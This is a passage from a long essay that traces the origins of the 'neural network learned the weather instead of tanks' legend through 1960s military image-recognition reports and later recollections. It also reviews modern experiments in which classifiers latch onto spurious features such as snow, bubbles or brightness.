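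As an invented example of how a classifier could use this difference, suppose the Laplacian values in a patch of 1,000 points follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 on cloudy days and 100 on sunny days. With the cut-off at 100, about 23 points are edges on a cloudy day and about 159 on a sunny one. A unit that outputs "yes" when more than 90 points are edges could tell sunny days from cloudy ones almost perfectly. If all the tank samples came from sunny days, the formula for the weights would give every point a weight of about 2.1 in favour of "tank".

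Converting a picture to black and white does not by itself remove information about its brightness. Rosenfeld's *An Approach to Automatic Photographic Interpretation*, a 1962 paper written at Budd Electronics, proposed converting aerial photographs to black and white by the method printers use for newspaper pictures. Rosenfeld noted that the picture's average density (how dark the film is) can still be calculated from the lengths of the white and black stretches along a line. If the white stretches average three points and the black ones average one, three quarters of the points are white. In Philco's case, the Laplacian protected against a brightness shortcut, and the conversion to black and white added no further protection.

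Rosenfeld wanted to keep the brightness information in the photographs. He used average density and the number of contrasts in an area to divide photographs into types of terrain, and found that a simple model based on these two measures worked. Both measures would help a machine sort cities from open water, but in a badly collected set of tank pictures they could also indicate the weather.

The scanner also affects how much of the weather remains after the Laplacian is applied. Over most of its range, film darkens with the logarithm of the light that reaches it, so doubling the light adds roughly the same amount to the density everywhere. If the scanner records density, the Laplacian removes that change. If it records how much light passes through the film, the change multiplies every value by roughly the same factor, and the Laplacian keeps it. Longer development raises the film's contrast,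 and the Laplacian keeps that change too. This matters for Minsky's version of the story, in which the two rolls of film had been developed differently.

The preprocessing therefore makes some versions of the story very unlikely for Philco's classifier. In Pereira's version, the network learned only a difference in average intensity, and the Laplacian would have left little of that difference. In Dreyfus's version, the network learned to tell a forest with shadows from one without, which it could still have learned from edges.

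Philco's choice of photographs would have been the better protection against learning the weather. Branwen believes the aircraft flew too low for clouds to appear in the pictures, but clouds above an aircraft still dim the ground and soften shadows. Branwen also thinks the lighting was similar, and perhaps controlled, in photographs with and without tanks. If so, the machine could not have used lighting to tell them apart. The Philco project would then not have made the mistake in the story, though the same machine could have made it with different photographs.

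Like Philco, the Stanford Research Institute discarded shades of grey in an early study of aerial photographs for a Signal Corps laboratory. The institute, now called SRI, has put the study online (SRI, 2021). In one part, researchers used methods from the graphic arts to remove the grey scale and produce solid outlines. In another, they built a small pattern-recognition machine. Removing shades of grey left less information for the primitive machines of the time to handle, and any protection against learning the weather may have been a side effect.

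### Perceptrons and CONFLEX in intelligence files

Other groups were doing similar work for the Air Force and the Navy. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) is a memo on two briefings that March, with technical papers attached. The censor blacked out most company names, but several papers come from the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, where Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron.

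By then the perceptron researchers were putting most of their effort into preparing the pictures. Their program compared each point with a square frame of points around it, and marked the point if it differed from the frame's average by more than twice the frame's standard deviation. The program then separated the marked patches, centred each one, turned it upright and enlarged it to a standard size. A classifier of the perceptron type then received each patch as a black silhouette on a white background.

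This test removes more than the Laplacian does, because neither brightness nor contrast affects the result, apart from a small fixed minimum in the rule. Suppose the frame has an average brightness of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the point inside it has a brightness of 100. The difference of 40 is more than the limit of 20, which is twice the standard deviation, so the program marks the point. At half the contrast, the difference is 20 and the limit is 10, so the program still marks it. Shadows remain a problem, and the researchers named shapes joined by shadow among the hardest cases.

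One of the attached papers, dated June 1962, explains perceptron training with a model made of paper. The model has ten units, each connected to some of the points in a small picture, and it learns to tell P from E, with each letter shown in four positions. After training, a P in the first position switches on units 5, 7 and 8, whose weights are 4, −6 and −5. Adding a constant of 10 gives 3, and a positive sum means P. An E in the first position switches on units 2, 5 and 6, whose weights are −12, 4 and −4. Adding the same constant gives −2, which means E. The model classifies all eight letters correctly, but these are the letters it was trained on.

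The CIA file also contains illustrations for a talk in Washington on 20 December 1962, including the results of a recognition experiment with artificial silhouettes. The classifier recognised 59 of 60 "tanks", 59 of 60 ships, 86 of 90 buildings and all 240 aircraft of four types. It also classified 262 of 270 other shapes correctly.

These "tanks" were probably storage tanks, not armoured vehicles. The paper on the system's design mentions "tanks" once without explanation, but it lists storage tanks as compact objects, with aircraft, buildings and runways. Rosenfeld's paper of the same year also gives storage tanks as an example of a target, along with airfields, ships and planes. From above, a storage tank is a plain disc, which is easy for a machine to recognise. The score of 59 out of 60 is therefore weak evidence that the system could recognise armoured vehicles. The silhouettes were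 also drawn to resemble the intended output of the preprocessing, so the test skipped detecting objects in a real photograph, which the researchers considered the hardest part of the task.

The second briefing covered CONFLEX I, short for "conditioned reflex", another learning machine, which its builders had finished in November 1962. In a demonstration that impressed the memo's writer, it learned to identify photographs of the company's staff. The writer thought this young company might produce the first practical device for recognising targets, and considered the perceptron group thorough but slow. The Air Force was paying for one of the two efforts. The Navy could no longer fund the other, evidently the perceptron work, which was due to end in June.

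CONFLEX reappears in *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, dated 29 April 1966, with the contractor's name again blacked out. Prenormalisation means removing differences that should not affect the answer, in this case the position and direction of the target. The scanner moved a narrow slit across the photograph at many angles and recorded the light passing through it as a waveform. The same waveform arrives earlier or later if the target moves sideways, and the waveforms arrive in a different order if it turns. The researchers therefore measured the waveforms in a way that ignored their timing and trained a classifier on the measurements.

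The CONFLEX I machine then broke down, and the researchers had to simulate it on two ordinary computers. They measured the waveforms in two ways. In the time-domain method, electronic filters compared each waveform with ten standard curves. In the frequency-domain method, the equipment analysed which frequencies each waveform contained.

The table shows the results of this work beside those for the 1962 silhouettes.

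| Test | Pictures | Targets recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, CIA file, perceptron-type classifier, all objects | artificial silhouettes | 444 of 450 (98.7%), including 59 of 60 "tanks" | 8 of 270 (3.0%) |
| 1966, time domain, tanks against background | photographs not used in training | 88.9% of tanks | 38.6% of backgrounds |
| 1966, time domain, tanks in four directions | a second set of tank photographs | 178 of 206 (86.4%) | not tested |
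| 1966, frequency domain, all targets against background | mostly training photographs, turned or shifted | 362 of 471 (76.9%) | 150 of 408 (36.8%) |

For the first 1966 test, the researchers reported an overall score of 84.3%, with 88.9% on tanks and 61.4% on backgrounds. About 83% of the test pictures must therefore have contained tanks, so a machine that labelled every picture "tank" would have done nearly as well, scoring about 83%. With equal numbers of tanks and backgrounds, the classifier would have scored about 75%.

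The test with tanks in four directions included no images without tanks, so it could not measure false alarms. The classifier recognised tanks about equally well in all four directions, with scores from 83% to 90%, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In this report "tanks" more likely means armoured vehicles than storage tanks. The researchers got their photographs from the Army and the Air Force. They aligned each target along its long axis and then turned it to test whether a machine could cope with rotation, which would be pointless for a round storage tank. However, the list of targets has a separate entry for tactical vehicles such as trucks, which could mean that armoured vehicles were in that entry and the "tanks" were for storage.

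The scores are very different from the one in the story. If all the tank pictures had shared some accidental feature that the machine could detect, such as the weather, it would have classified almost all the backgrounds correctly too. Instead it mistook nearly four in ten backgrounds for tanks. The photographs could still have contained a weaker bias, or one that the scanner did not register. The researchers said they had a limited number of pictures, and did not say whether the tanks and the backgrounds came from the same flights.

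Even the modest frequency-domain results might have been of some use in practice. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 photographs contain a target. At the rates in the table, the machine would pass on about 8 of the 10, along with about 364 photographs without a target, so the interpreters would examine about 372 photographs instead of 1,000. The researchers considered false alarms less serious than missed targets. They wrote that a false alarm about missiles in Cuba would have been embarrassing, but missing them could have been disastrous.

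### How the researchers tested their machines

Separating test pictures from training pictures was already routine. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, published in Bell Labs' technical journal in March 1962, describes designing a machine from one set of samples, testing it on a different set and using the share of mistakes to estimate its error rate. It calls this the popular procedure and examines how good the estimate is and how it improves with more samples.

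A perfect test score is stronger evidence when there are more test pictures. A classifier that gets 3% of pictures wrong will still get 100 out of 100 right about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is about 0.048. After a perfect score on 100 pictures, the researchers in the tank story could therefore have been fairly confident that the true error rate was below 3%, but only for pictures collected in the same way.

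The contractor behind the 1966 report tested the system on the training pictures after turning or shifting them, which it called "memorization," and on different pictures of the same classes, which it called "generalization." Most of the experiments tested memorization because generalization tests were harder to set up, and the researchers argued that either kind would show whether the system was unaffected by rotation. The general results combine the two, so readers could easily miss that most of the tests were of memorization.

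The researchers also suspected that they had overtrained the classifier. They had trained it until it made no mistakes, which forced it to fit even very poor examples, and they thought this might explain some of its later errors. This is an early description of overfitting. They were less explicit about bias shared by the training and test pictures, though they took precautions against it in one experiment.

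That experiment used simple geometric shapes, such as triangles, squares and circles. The researchers gave every shape the same area so that each let through the same amount of light. A classifier could not separate them by measuring total light, which is how the perceptron in Minsky's version of the tank story worked. The classifier distinguished all the test octagons from the test circles after three passes through the training examples, but it recognised only 54% of the squares when it had to tell them from other rectangles.

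They had no such control over the aerial photographs. In an appendix they complained that each company tested its device on photographs that happened to suit it, "since good results promote any program". One company's machine might classify a picture as an airfield and another's as a bridge, and nobody could say which machine was better. They asked the government agencies that supplied the photographs to set up a shared film library showing each kind of target in a range of directions, scales, surroundings, seasons and film qualities. They wanted it to compare contractors, but it would also have exposed a network that relied on the weather.

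## Recollections of where the story came from

No known report from the 1960s describes a network that learned the weather. Only a few personal recollections, written down or told decades later, link that decade's research to the tank story. Most of these people mix what they saw with what they heard from others or worked out later.

### Fredkin's remark in Los Angeles

On 26 February 2013 Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky to say that the tank story "comes from me". He wrote that about half a century earlier he had gone to a meeting in Los Angeles where someone gave a paper on a "random net" that could learn to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, he recalled, he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them was from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from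 a dim one. It is plausible that he was in the audience, because in the early 1960s he founded Information International, which worked on digitising and reading images, much of it for military customers.

Fredkin was at the talk and made the remark himself. He must have inferred that the story came from his remark, since he could not have traced it from one listener to the next. He may have heard the tank story years later and recognised his own point, although someone else could have made the same point about another machine. He does not report the speaker's answer or say that anyone tested the network again. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen takes this to mean that nobody confirmed the suggestion. Fredkin knew many people in a small field, so he would probably have heard of a confirmation and mentioned it.

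Fredkin's account fits the earliest printed versions. Dreyfus's network relied on shadows and Pereira's on average brightness. Fredkin's remark includes both the weather as the cause and brightness as what the network measured, so both versions could have come from it. He also puts the tanks in the sun, as Dreyfus did. But by 2013 the printed versions had been circulating for twenty years and may have influenced his memory, though his account has none of their details about the Pentagon, the 200 photographs or the second set of pictures.

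He also writes of "the two pictures", as if the speaker had shown only one of each kind. If the network was trained on just those two, his objection was stronger than he made it sound. Take a threshold unit wired straight to the picture, with all its weights at zero. Write x₁ to x_N for the brightness values of the tank picture and y₁ to y_N for those of the empty field. After one correction for each picture, the weight at point i is xᵢ − yᵢ, and the unit's sum for the tank picture exceeds its sum for the empty field by

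(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_N − y_N)²

This is greater than zero whenever the pictures differ, so the unit can always separate them with a threshold between the two sums. The formula also gives the share that each point contributes to the separation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each picture has 10,000 points. The field has a brightness of 150 in the sun and 90 under cloud, and a tank covers 100 points with a brightness of 60. In the squared difference between a sunny picture with a tank and a cloudy picture without one, the 9,900 points of open field contribute 60² each, or 35,640,000, and the tank's 100 points contribute 30² each, or 90,000. The tank therefore accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the difference. With a threshold halfway between the unit's sums for the two pictures, the unit would report a tank in an empty field on a sunny day and miss a real one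 under cloud.

Fredkin may have meant only that there were two kinds of picture, and that the speaker's slides showed one of each. The result would still be much the same if all the pictures of each kind had the same light and nobody had evened out the brightness first. So if he remembered the pictures correctly, the network very probably learned the weather, at least in part, whether or not anyone checked.

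### Minsky's chorales and Minsky's tanks

In *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, Minsky told two stories of networks that succeeded by accident. The documentary director Christopher Sykes filmed him in late January 2011, and the video went online that May. Minsky said he had a friend in Italy with a perceptron that could look at pages of music. The friend gave it chorales by Bach and chorales by students at the local conservatory, and it learned to tell them apart. Minsky looked through the pages and found that one set had a single whole note in a bottom corner. The other set, which he thought was the students', usually had four quarter notes there. He told his friend, who went through the data and agreed that the machine had been using the corner.

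A perceptron could do this without any information about music. A whole note is a hollow oval, while a quarter note has a filled head and a stem, so four quarter notes put several times as much ink on the paper. A unit that gave weight only to the points in that corner would have measured darkness, as in the tank story, but over a small part of the picture.

This is first-hand testimony. Minsky says he found the clue himself and the machine's owner checked it. But he gives no date, does not name the friend, and places the notes first in the lower left corner and then in the lower right. It is also unclear how far the notes were an accident. If Bach's chorales tended to end on a long note, the machine had found a real but trivial difference in the music. Minsky does not say whether the machine failed on other scores.

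Minsky then said that "a similar thing" had happened at an American research institution. A perceptron had learned to separate pictures of a forest with camouflaged tanks from pictures without them, without making any mistakes. A few hours later its builders found that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, so one set of pictures was a little darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total light. He names no institution, person or year here, and does not claim to have been there. His account is hearsay, although he knew most of the early researchers.

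In nearly all the other versions, the network fails on new pictures. In Minsky's, the builders find the mistake within hours, which would have left the Pentagon no time to take more photographs. Somebody would have found it by looking at the pictures they already had, as Fredkin says he did. The two accounts may therefore go back to the same event, but they are not independent. Fredkin later taught at MIT, where Minsky had founded the artificial intelligence laboratory, and either man could have heard the story from the other. If Minsky heard it from Fredkin, he was presenting a remark from the audience as established fact when he told the story on camera.

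Minsky had been telling some version of the story for years. Tom White recalled in October 2017 that Minsky had told one in classes at MIT about twenty years earlier, apparently saying that the results were classified. That would fit Philco's project, since the Army did classify its final reports, but it would also fit most military research, and a good storyteller might add the detail anyway.

Minsky also had a side in the argument over perceptrons. In *The problem with perceptrons*, part of the same interview, he said that networks without loops could not learn to count the objects in a picture. He was still annoyed at colleagues who believed a "false rumor" that a different way of training had removed the limitation. A perceptron that measures only the total light also exactly illustrates his and Papert's theorem about units that ignore position. He may have remembered the case because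 it fitted the theorem, or the theorem may have shaped his memory of it.

### Pigeons and a lecture

The other memories are of hearing the story. Chris Brew recalled, thirty-three years later, a 1984 version with pigeons. Psychologists had been training pigeons to sort photographs since the 1960s, so a story about pigeons could easily have become one about a neural network, or the reverse. If Brew has the year right, the story was circulating at least eight years before Dreyfus printed it. Brew does not say who told him the story or what sort of tanks the pigeons were looking for.

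The reader who heard it in 1990 was almost certain that the lecturer was Libor Spacek. To make a point about context, the lecturer said that he came from Czechoslovakia and expected to see tanks on a motorway, which most British people did not. The two recollections show that people were using the story as a lesson before 1992, and that one teller had already left out the neural network. They are not evidence of whether the Army made the mistake.

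### From a remark to a fact

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reconstructs how the story got from Fredkin's remark to Dreyfus's text. In Branwen's account, Kanal and Randall present their early work on tanks at a meeting some time between 1960 and 1963. Fredkin, in the audience, asks whether the network has learned brightness instead of shapes, and nobody can answer on the spot. A listener, or Fredkin himself, thinks it a good point about careless research and repeats it. As the story spreads, the question turns into a claim that the network had been detecting brightness.

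In Branwen's account, the engineers cannot deny the story because the Army has classified their results. The anecdote keeps spreading, but little of it survives except the ending, so each teller invents a different explanation of how the researchers found out and why one set of pictures was brighter. Eventually a version reaches Dreyfus, who prints it, which settles its form.

The reconstruction accounts for the contradictions between the versions and for the lack of an original report, without assuming that anyone lied. It requires only a small change from a suggestion to a fact, smaller than Branwen makes it. In the email, Fredkin says he told the meeting that the difference in weather was "obvious", rather than asking about it, so a listener could have repeated his remark as fact almost unchanged.

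Fredkin's email supports the remark, and Dreyfus's texts contain the finished story. The only evidence from the thirty years or so in between is Brew's pigeons and the 1990 lecture, and no one has found a version from the 1960s or 1970s that tells the punchline as fact instead of asking it as a question. Dreyfus taught at MIT for most of the 1960s and wrote a critical report on artificial intelligence for the RAND Corporation in 1965. If people in those circles had been telling the story then, it would have been very useful to him, but it does not appear in his 1972 book, so he probably heard it later.

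Philco's engineers were also less silent than the reconstruction requires. Harley, Kanal and Randall defended their approach to screening photographs in a 1968 article, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. They could not publish the classified results, but the article gave them a chance to say that their machine did not rely on brightness. When Kanal recalled the tank project in print in 1991, he complained about the secrecy and the lost funding but did not mention any rumour. Given his grievance about how the Army had treated his work, he would probably have mentioned it if he had known that the whole field was laughing at the project. This suggests that he had never heard the story or did not think it was about him.

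### Whether Fredkin heard Philco's engineers

Fredkin names no speaker and no company. Branwen makes the connection with Philco, and the match is poor at several points:

| | Fredkin's account of the talk | Philco's project |
|---|---|---|
| Place | a meeting in Los Angeles | a company in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania |
| Date | about fifty years before 2013 | design in 1962 and 1963, paper in 1964 |
| Machine | a "random net" that could be trained | layers of threshold units, with weights calculated from statistics |
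| Pictures | the same field with and without tanks | aerial photographs of targets and of other scenes |
| Light | sunny with tanks, cloudy without | similar in both, as far as Branwen could judge |
| Result | not mentioned | good, according to Kanal |

The dates agree, but "about half a century" could mean any year from the late 1950s to the late 1960s. The difference in place matters little, since engineers travel to meetings. Branwen guesses that the meeting was at Caltech or at RAND, in nearby Santa Monica. It could also have been one of the joint computer conferences, which drew much of the American computer industry. Between 1959 and the spring of 1964 they were held in Los Angeles only once, in May 1961. Kanal dates the design of Philco's network to 1962 and 1963, so if Fredkin spoke at that conference, he was criticising someone else's machine.

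"Random net" is a strange description of the system in the paper by Kanal and Randall, whose decision functions used features that the engineers had designed from samples of targets and other images. In Rosenblatt's perceptron, by contrast, the connections between the photocells and the intermediate units were random. Dreyfus and his brother also placed the story in the early days of the perceptron, and Minsky called his machine a perceptron. Fredkin may have used the phrase loosely, as people did for any network that learned. But three accounts suggest a perceptron, and none describes anything like Philco's design.

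The lighting is the most serious difficulty. If Philco's photographs with and without tanks had similar lighting, the audience could not have found it obvious that one set was sunny and the other cloudy. Either Philco's speaker showed other pictures at an earlier stage of the work, Fredkin's memory is wrong, or he saw another project's photographs.

Philco's engineers had already written about the Laplacian and brightness in 1962, which also counts against Branwen's speculation that Fredkin's remark may have prompted the black-and-white processing in the 1964 paper. A speaker from Philco in 1963 would therefore have had a good answer to Fredkin's objection. A speaker with no answer would fit a group that fed its photographs to the network more or less unprocessed.

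Several other groups were training machines on aerial photographs. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* covers two of these groups. The company that built one of the machines, CONFLEX I, also wrote *Development of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, a proposal for a recogniser that would learn from examples of each kind of image and then classify new ones. The proposal listed earlier contracts on recognising patterns and video signals.

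The 1966 *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* describes a network that fits Fredkin's description better than Philco's network does in one respect, because its designers trained it step by step. The program turned the output of each of ten filters into 100 values of plus or minus one, then adjusted the weights on those values until it classified each training example correctly by a set margin. This network wasn't random either, but it shows that a talk about a trained machine and tanks could have been about a network other than Philco's.

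Philco therefore remains a candidate, mainly because it worked for the Army on tanks in the right years. But Fredkin's account could be entirely accurate and have nothing to do with Philco, in which case the classification of Philco's reports would not explain why nobody contradicted the rumour.

### A real failure, or a lesson somebody made up

Another possibility is that the network did fail and the people responsible kept quiet. Minsky thought this was normal. In *Why we should publish failures in AI research* (2011), he complained that researchers hardly ever publish a paper saying that they trained a machine on thousands of pictures and it did little better than chance. He said a physicist can win a Nobel Prize for showing that a theory is wrong, but an AI researcher who publishes a failure may lose the company that funds the work. He turned to this topic right after discussing the tanks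 in the interview.

Agrawala had described a similar gap in 1977. He wrote in his preface that the literature contained no fully documented case histories of pattern recognition in use, except for machines that read printed characters. Companies described newer commercial systems only in general terms and often left out crucial details to protect their secrets. A historian looking for a detailed account of a system from those years, successful or not, will therefore often find nothing.

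Branwen's main argument against an unpublished failure is that the Army had few neural network projects for tanks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of neural networks does not mention tanks, and most of the papers that Branwen's searches turned up were about vats, such as chemical mixing tanks. But Schmidhuber was writing about advances in method, so he had no reason to include an Army contractor's disappointing recogniser. The searches may also have missed such work because it was described in other words. The 1966 report, for instance, is about an "adaptive recognition system", and its title mentions only screening imagery.

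Branwen also uses secrecy to explain why Philco's engineers never denied the rumour, but ignores it when he treats Fredkin's silence about any confirmation as a sign that there was none. If the Army could keep the engineers from saying that their network worked, it could also keep them from admitting that Fredkin had been right, so he might not have heard even if he was.

The only positive evidence that the failure really happened is Minsky's hearsay. No one claims to have trained the network, taken the photographs or been in the room when the results came in. People who tell the story in detail either copied the details or can't say where they got them. Fredkin is the only person who says he was there, and he remembers a suggestion rather than an actual failure.

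The other possibility is that one or more teachers made up the example. Anyone who had to explain Minsky and Papert's theorem to students in the 1970s needed a picture in which the total amount of light gave the wrong answer. The Army was paying for much of the research, so tanks would have come to mind easily. Brew's pigeons fit this explanation well, because a teacher who cares only about the moral can change the learner between lectures. The explanation also fits the early tellers, several of whom were giving a tutorial or warning colleagues about badly chosen data.

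The idea that teachers made up the story independently explains the tanks less well. Teachers working separately would have chosen a variety of objects, such as ships, aircraft and missile sites, which the Army and Navy also wanted to find. Tellers change almost everything else, including the country and the decade, but keep the tanks. This suggests that the story has a single origin, but not whether that origin was an event, a remark or an invention.

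These explanations can overlap. Fredkin's remark may have been correct, in which case a real network had a fault that nobody wrote about, and a teacher may then have added the embarrassing test that makes it a good story. Judging by the recollections alone, this seems at least as likely as pure invention. It requires only that one speaker used badly matched pictures and that the audience remembered the objection better than the paper.

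### When a missing report counts as evidence

A search that finds nothing is evidence against an event only so far as the event would have left something to find. This can be put as a formula. Let r be the probability that a real failure would have left a report which the searchers would have found and recognised by now. If there was no failure, they were certain to find nothing. If there was one, they had a probability of 1 − r of finding nothing. The odds that the failure happened therefore change as follows:

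odds after the search = odds before the search × (1 − r)

Someone who starts at even odds and thinks r is 80% should end up at odds of 0.2 to 1, or a probability of about 17%. If r is only 10%, the odds are 0.9 to 1 and the probability is still about 47%. Both values of r are invented, but they show how two people can draw different conclusions from the same failed search because they disagree about r.

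For a report to turn up, somebody has to notice the fault and write it down, the document has to survive and become public, and a searcher has to recognise it. Minsky's point about failures makes a journal paper less likely, but it applies less to government work, because contractors had to deliver final reports whether or not the machine worked. The 1966 report, for example, openly describes the project's troubles. A contractor whose tank detector had failed would probably have had to tell the Army something, even if only in delicate terms.

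Such a report is much harder to obtain. The CIA released the 1966 report in 2005, but the file on the agency's website has a creation date of December 2016, so an earlier online search would probably have missed it. Branwen lists the places searched for versions of the story, including Google's book and scholarly indexes, a large library of pirated books and several discussion sites. These are good places to look for a textbook or a journal article, but poor ones for a typed report that an Army laboratory filed in 1963.

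Time also weakens the argument from missing witnesses. An engineer who was thirty-five in 1963 was sixty-four when Dreyfus printed the story, and close to ninety when Kaufman asked in 2015 why no participant had come forward. Pereira's question in 1994 came at a better time, but it mostly reached readers of an online newsletter about computer risks, few of whom were retired defence contractors. Each year after that, hearing from a witness became less likely and seeing a declassified document became more likely.

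The value of r depends mainly on the version of the story. Fraser's version, with its expensive mainframe and second set of photographs, would have produced contracts, invoices, test results and letters of complaint, and dozens of people would have known about it. No trace of any of this has turned up in fifty years, so it is reasonable to think that Fraser's version did not happen. The lack of a report is much weaker evidence against a version in which a researcher shows two badly matched sets of pictures and somebody points out the difference the same day, because an error like that may not have produced any documents.

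The talk that Fredkin remembered is easier to look for, because meetings print programmes. A programme or volume of abstracts from Los Angeles that listed a paper on tanks and a trained network would identify the speaker and possibly the photographs. It would also show whether Philco was involved, and perhaps how the network handled brightness. Branwen's essay cites no such document, and Fredkin's email is still the only evidence that the talk took place.

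## Rebuilding the failure, and documented cases like it

No document shows that the Army's network failed, but experiments can determine whether a network can fail in this way. Some researchers have deliberately built the fault into a classifier. Others have found it in their own work, usually after a very good test result.

### The tank story rebuilt

The closest reconstruction is in a 2022 post, *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of the company Aligned AI. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days. They then used these to fine-tune CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match some 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further on a smaller set of pictures. The post quotes Fraser's version of the story, in which the tanks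 stood under cloud, but its own tanks stand in the sun, as in Dreyfus's version.

The post shows 30 of the training pictures, ranked by how strongly the network classified them as tanks, and all the tanks are at one end. Leask and colleagues then imitated the Pentagon's test with a second collection of similar pictures, in which lighting was less closely correlated with the presence of tanks. They ranked 30 random pictures from it the same way. This time tanks and empty forests were mixed, and the end that should have held the tanks had more pictures without a tank than with one.

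They concluded that the network had learned to use brightness. The rankings make it fairly clear that it had not learned to recognise tanks, but they are weaker evidence that it used brightness. Bright days also have blue skies and sharp shadows, and pictures of tanks may come from different photographers than pictures of forests. Running the network on a darkened copy of one tank picture would have shown whether it was using brightness, but the post describes no such test. It also doesn't give accuracy figures or the number of pictures.

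Leask and colleagues' remedy relies on the labels allowing more than one rule. A program searches for a second rule that also fits the labelled pictures but gives different answers on the unlabelled ones. A person then looks at the pictures on which the two rules disagree most. In this case two were enough, a bright forest that only the old rule counted as a tank and a dark tank that only the new rule did. Seeing them side by side makes it clear which rule to keep. The researchers report that the second rule sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly, and they again show this as a ranking without a score.

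Unlike the corrections that need a label for the accidental feature, this method doesn't require anyone to think of the weather beforehand. But the unlabelled pictures must include some dark tanks or bright forests. The two rules would have agreed on all 200 of the original photographs, so the researchers in the story would still have needed pictures from the field, though not labels for them. The second rule may also rely on an accidental feature, such as the colour of the ground, in which case a third is needed. A reader of the post asked how the program worked and was told that a paper would follow.

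### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people would notice that it was bad. They chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They passed each picture through the first few layers of Inception, a network that Google had already trained on a large collection of photographs, and trained a simple classifier on the output. On 60 more pictures, it answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

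The wolf classifier's reliance on a light background at the bottom is nearly a brightness rule, applied to part of the picture. Minsky's friend in Italy had a machine that relied in much the same way on the ink in one corner of a page of music. The wolf classifier is therefore better evidence than the Aligned AI post that a classifier built on a pre-trained network can rely on how light a region is.

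Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the other two misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then showed them the same ten pictures with explanations and asked again.

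The explanations came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME divides a picture into regions, makes many copies with some of the regions blanked out, and runs the copies through the classifier. It then fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs, with one weight per region, so that a region gets a large weight if blanking it out changes the output a lot. For the husky picture, the regions with large weights were snow.

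| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three independent readers judged whether each student had mentioned the snow. At least 13 students must have changed their answer, but no control group saw the same pictures twice without explanations, so some students may have changed their answer just because they looked harder the second time. Ribeiro and colleagues call the sample small.

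The left-hand column is more relevant to the tank story. Fewer than half of these students suspected the snow from the pictures alone, although two of the ten pictures gave it away. The researchers in the tank story had 200 photographs and no wrong answers to make them suspicious. Fredkin's claim that he saw the difference in the light at once is believable, but a trained audience could easily have missed it.

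The same paper also reports an unplanned failure. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a standard classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using a public collection of posts to internet discussion groups that researchers had relied on for years. The classifier got 94.0% right on held-out messages from the collection, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects that they had collected separately, where guessing would score about 50%. It had learned words that were typical of the collection but had little to do with religion. They add that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers for this task that would not work elsewhere.

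This published result is close to the one in the tank story. After Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the misleading words by hand and retrained the classifier, it scored lower on the held-out messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by the held-out test would have picked the worse one. People without any training in machine learning could also improve the classifier by looking at the words LIME picked out and marking the irrelevant ones for removal. Three rounds of this took them under 11 minutes.

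### Covering up parts of a tank

Henderson and Rothe (2017) applied a similar idea in *Picasso*, a free program that shows which parts of a picture affect a network's answer. They introduced it with Yudkowsky's version of the tank story and asked whether such a tool could have helped the Army's researchers. They applied it to VGG16, a standard image network from 2014, using a 1918 photograph of American soldiers with Renault tanks.

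The program slides a blank square over the picture and records the network's output at each position. VGG16 still classified the picture as a tank when the square covered parts of the sky, but its confidence was much lower when the square covered parts of the treads. A saliency map shows how much the score for "tank" would change if each point became slightly brighter or darker. The points with the largest values were mostly on the tank.

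Nobody had trained this VGG16 on photographs with matching weather, so the experiment shows what the output looks like when nothing is wrong. The result for the sky is also less reassuring than it seems. Take the unit that answers "tank" whenever the average brightness is below 120, and give it a cloudy picture with an average of 90. A mid-grey square with a brightness of 128 that covers 4% of the picture raises the average by roughly

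0.04 × (128 − 90) ≈ 1.5

The answer is still "tank", and it would be the same if the square covered the treads, the trees or anything else. A network that had learned only brightness would therefore pass the test with the covered sky. Covering the treads would reveal the problem, because the answer would not change. The network's saliency map would also be flat, since every point has the same weight, −1/N.

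### Dietterich's insects

Thomas Dietterich's group at Oregon State University was building a machine to identify the larvae of stream insects, because the species that live in a stream indicate how clean the water is. The project's web page, *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science*, describes an early version in which someone drops the insect into a well of alcohol solution, a pump moves it along a plastic tube to the microscope, and a jet of liquid turns it for the camera.

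In an account quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Dietterich says that insect specimens from 54 classes were stored in boxes sorted by class. The students he had hired to photograph them went through one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so each class had its own bubble pattern. The classifier was "surprisingly good", but a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

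Dietterich was responsible for the project and the story reflects badly on him, so there is little reason to doubt it. He gives no figures or date. The project published a collection with the same number of classes, but he does not say whether the bubbles affected it. In the published collections, software cut each insect out of its background, which should remove most bubbles, but not those clinging to the insect.

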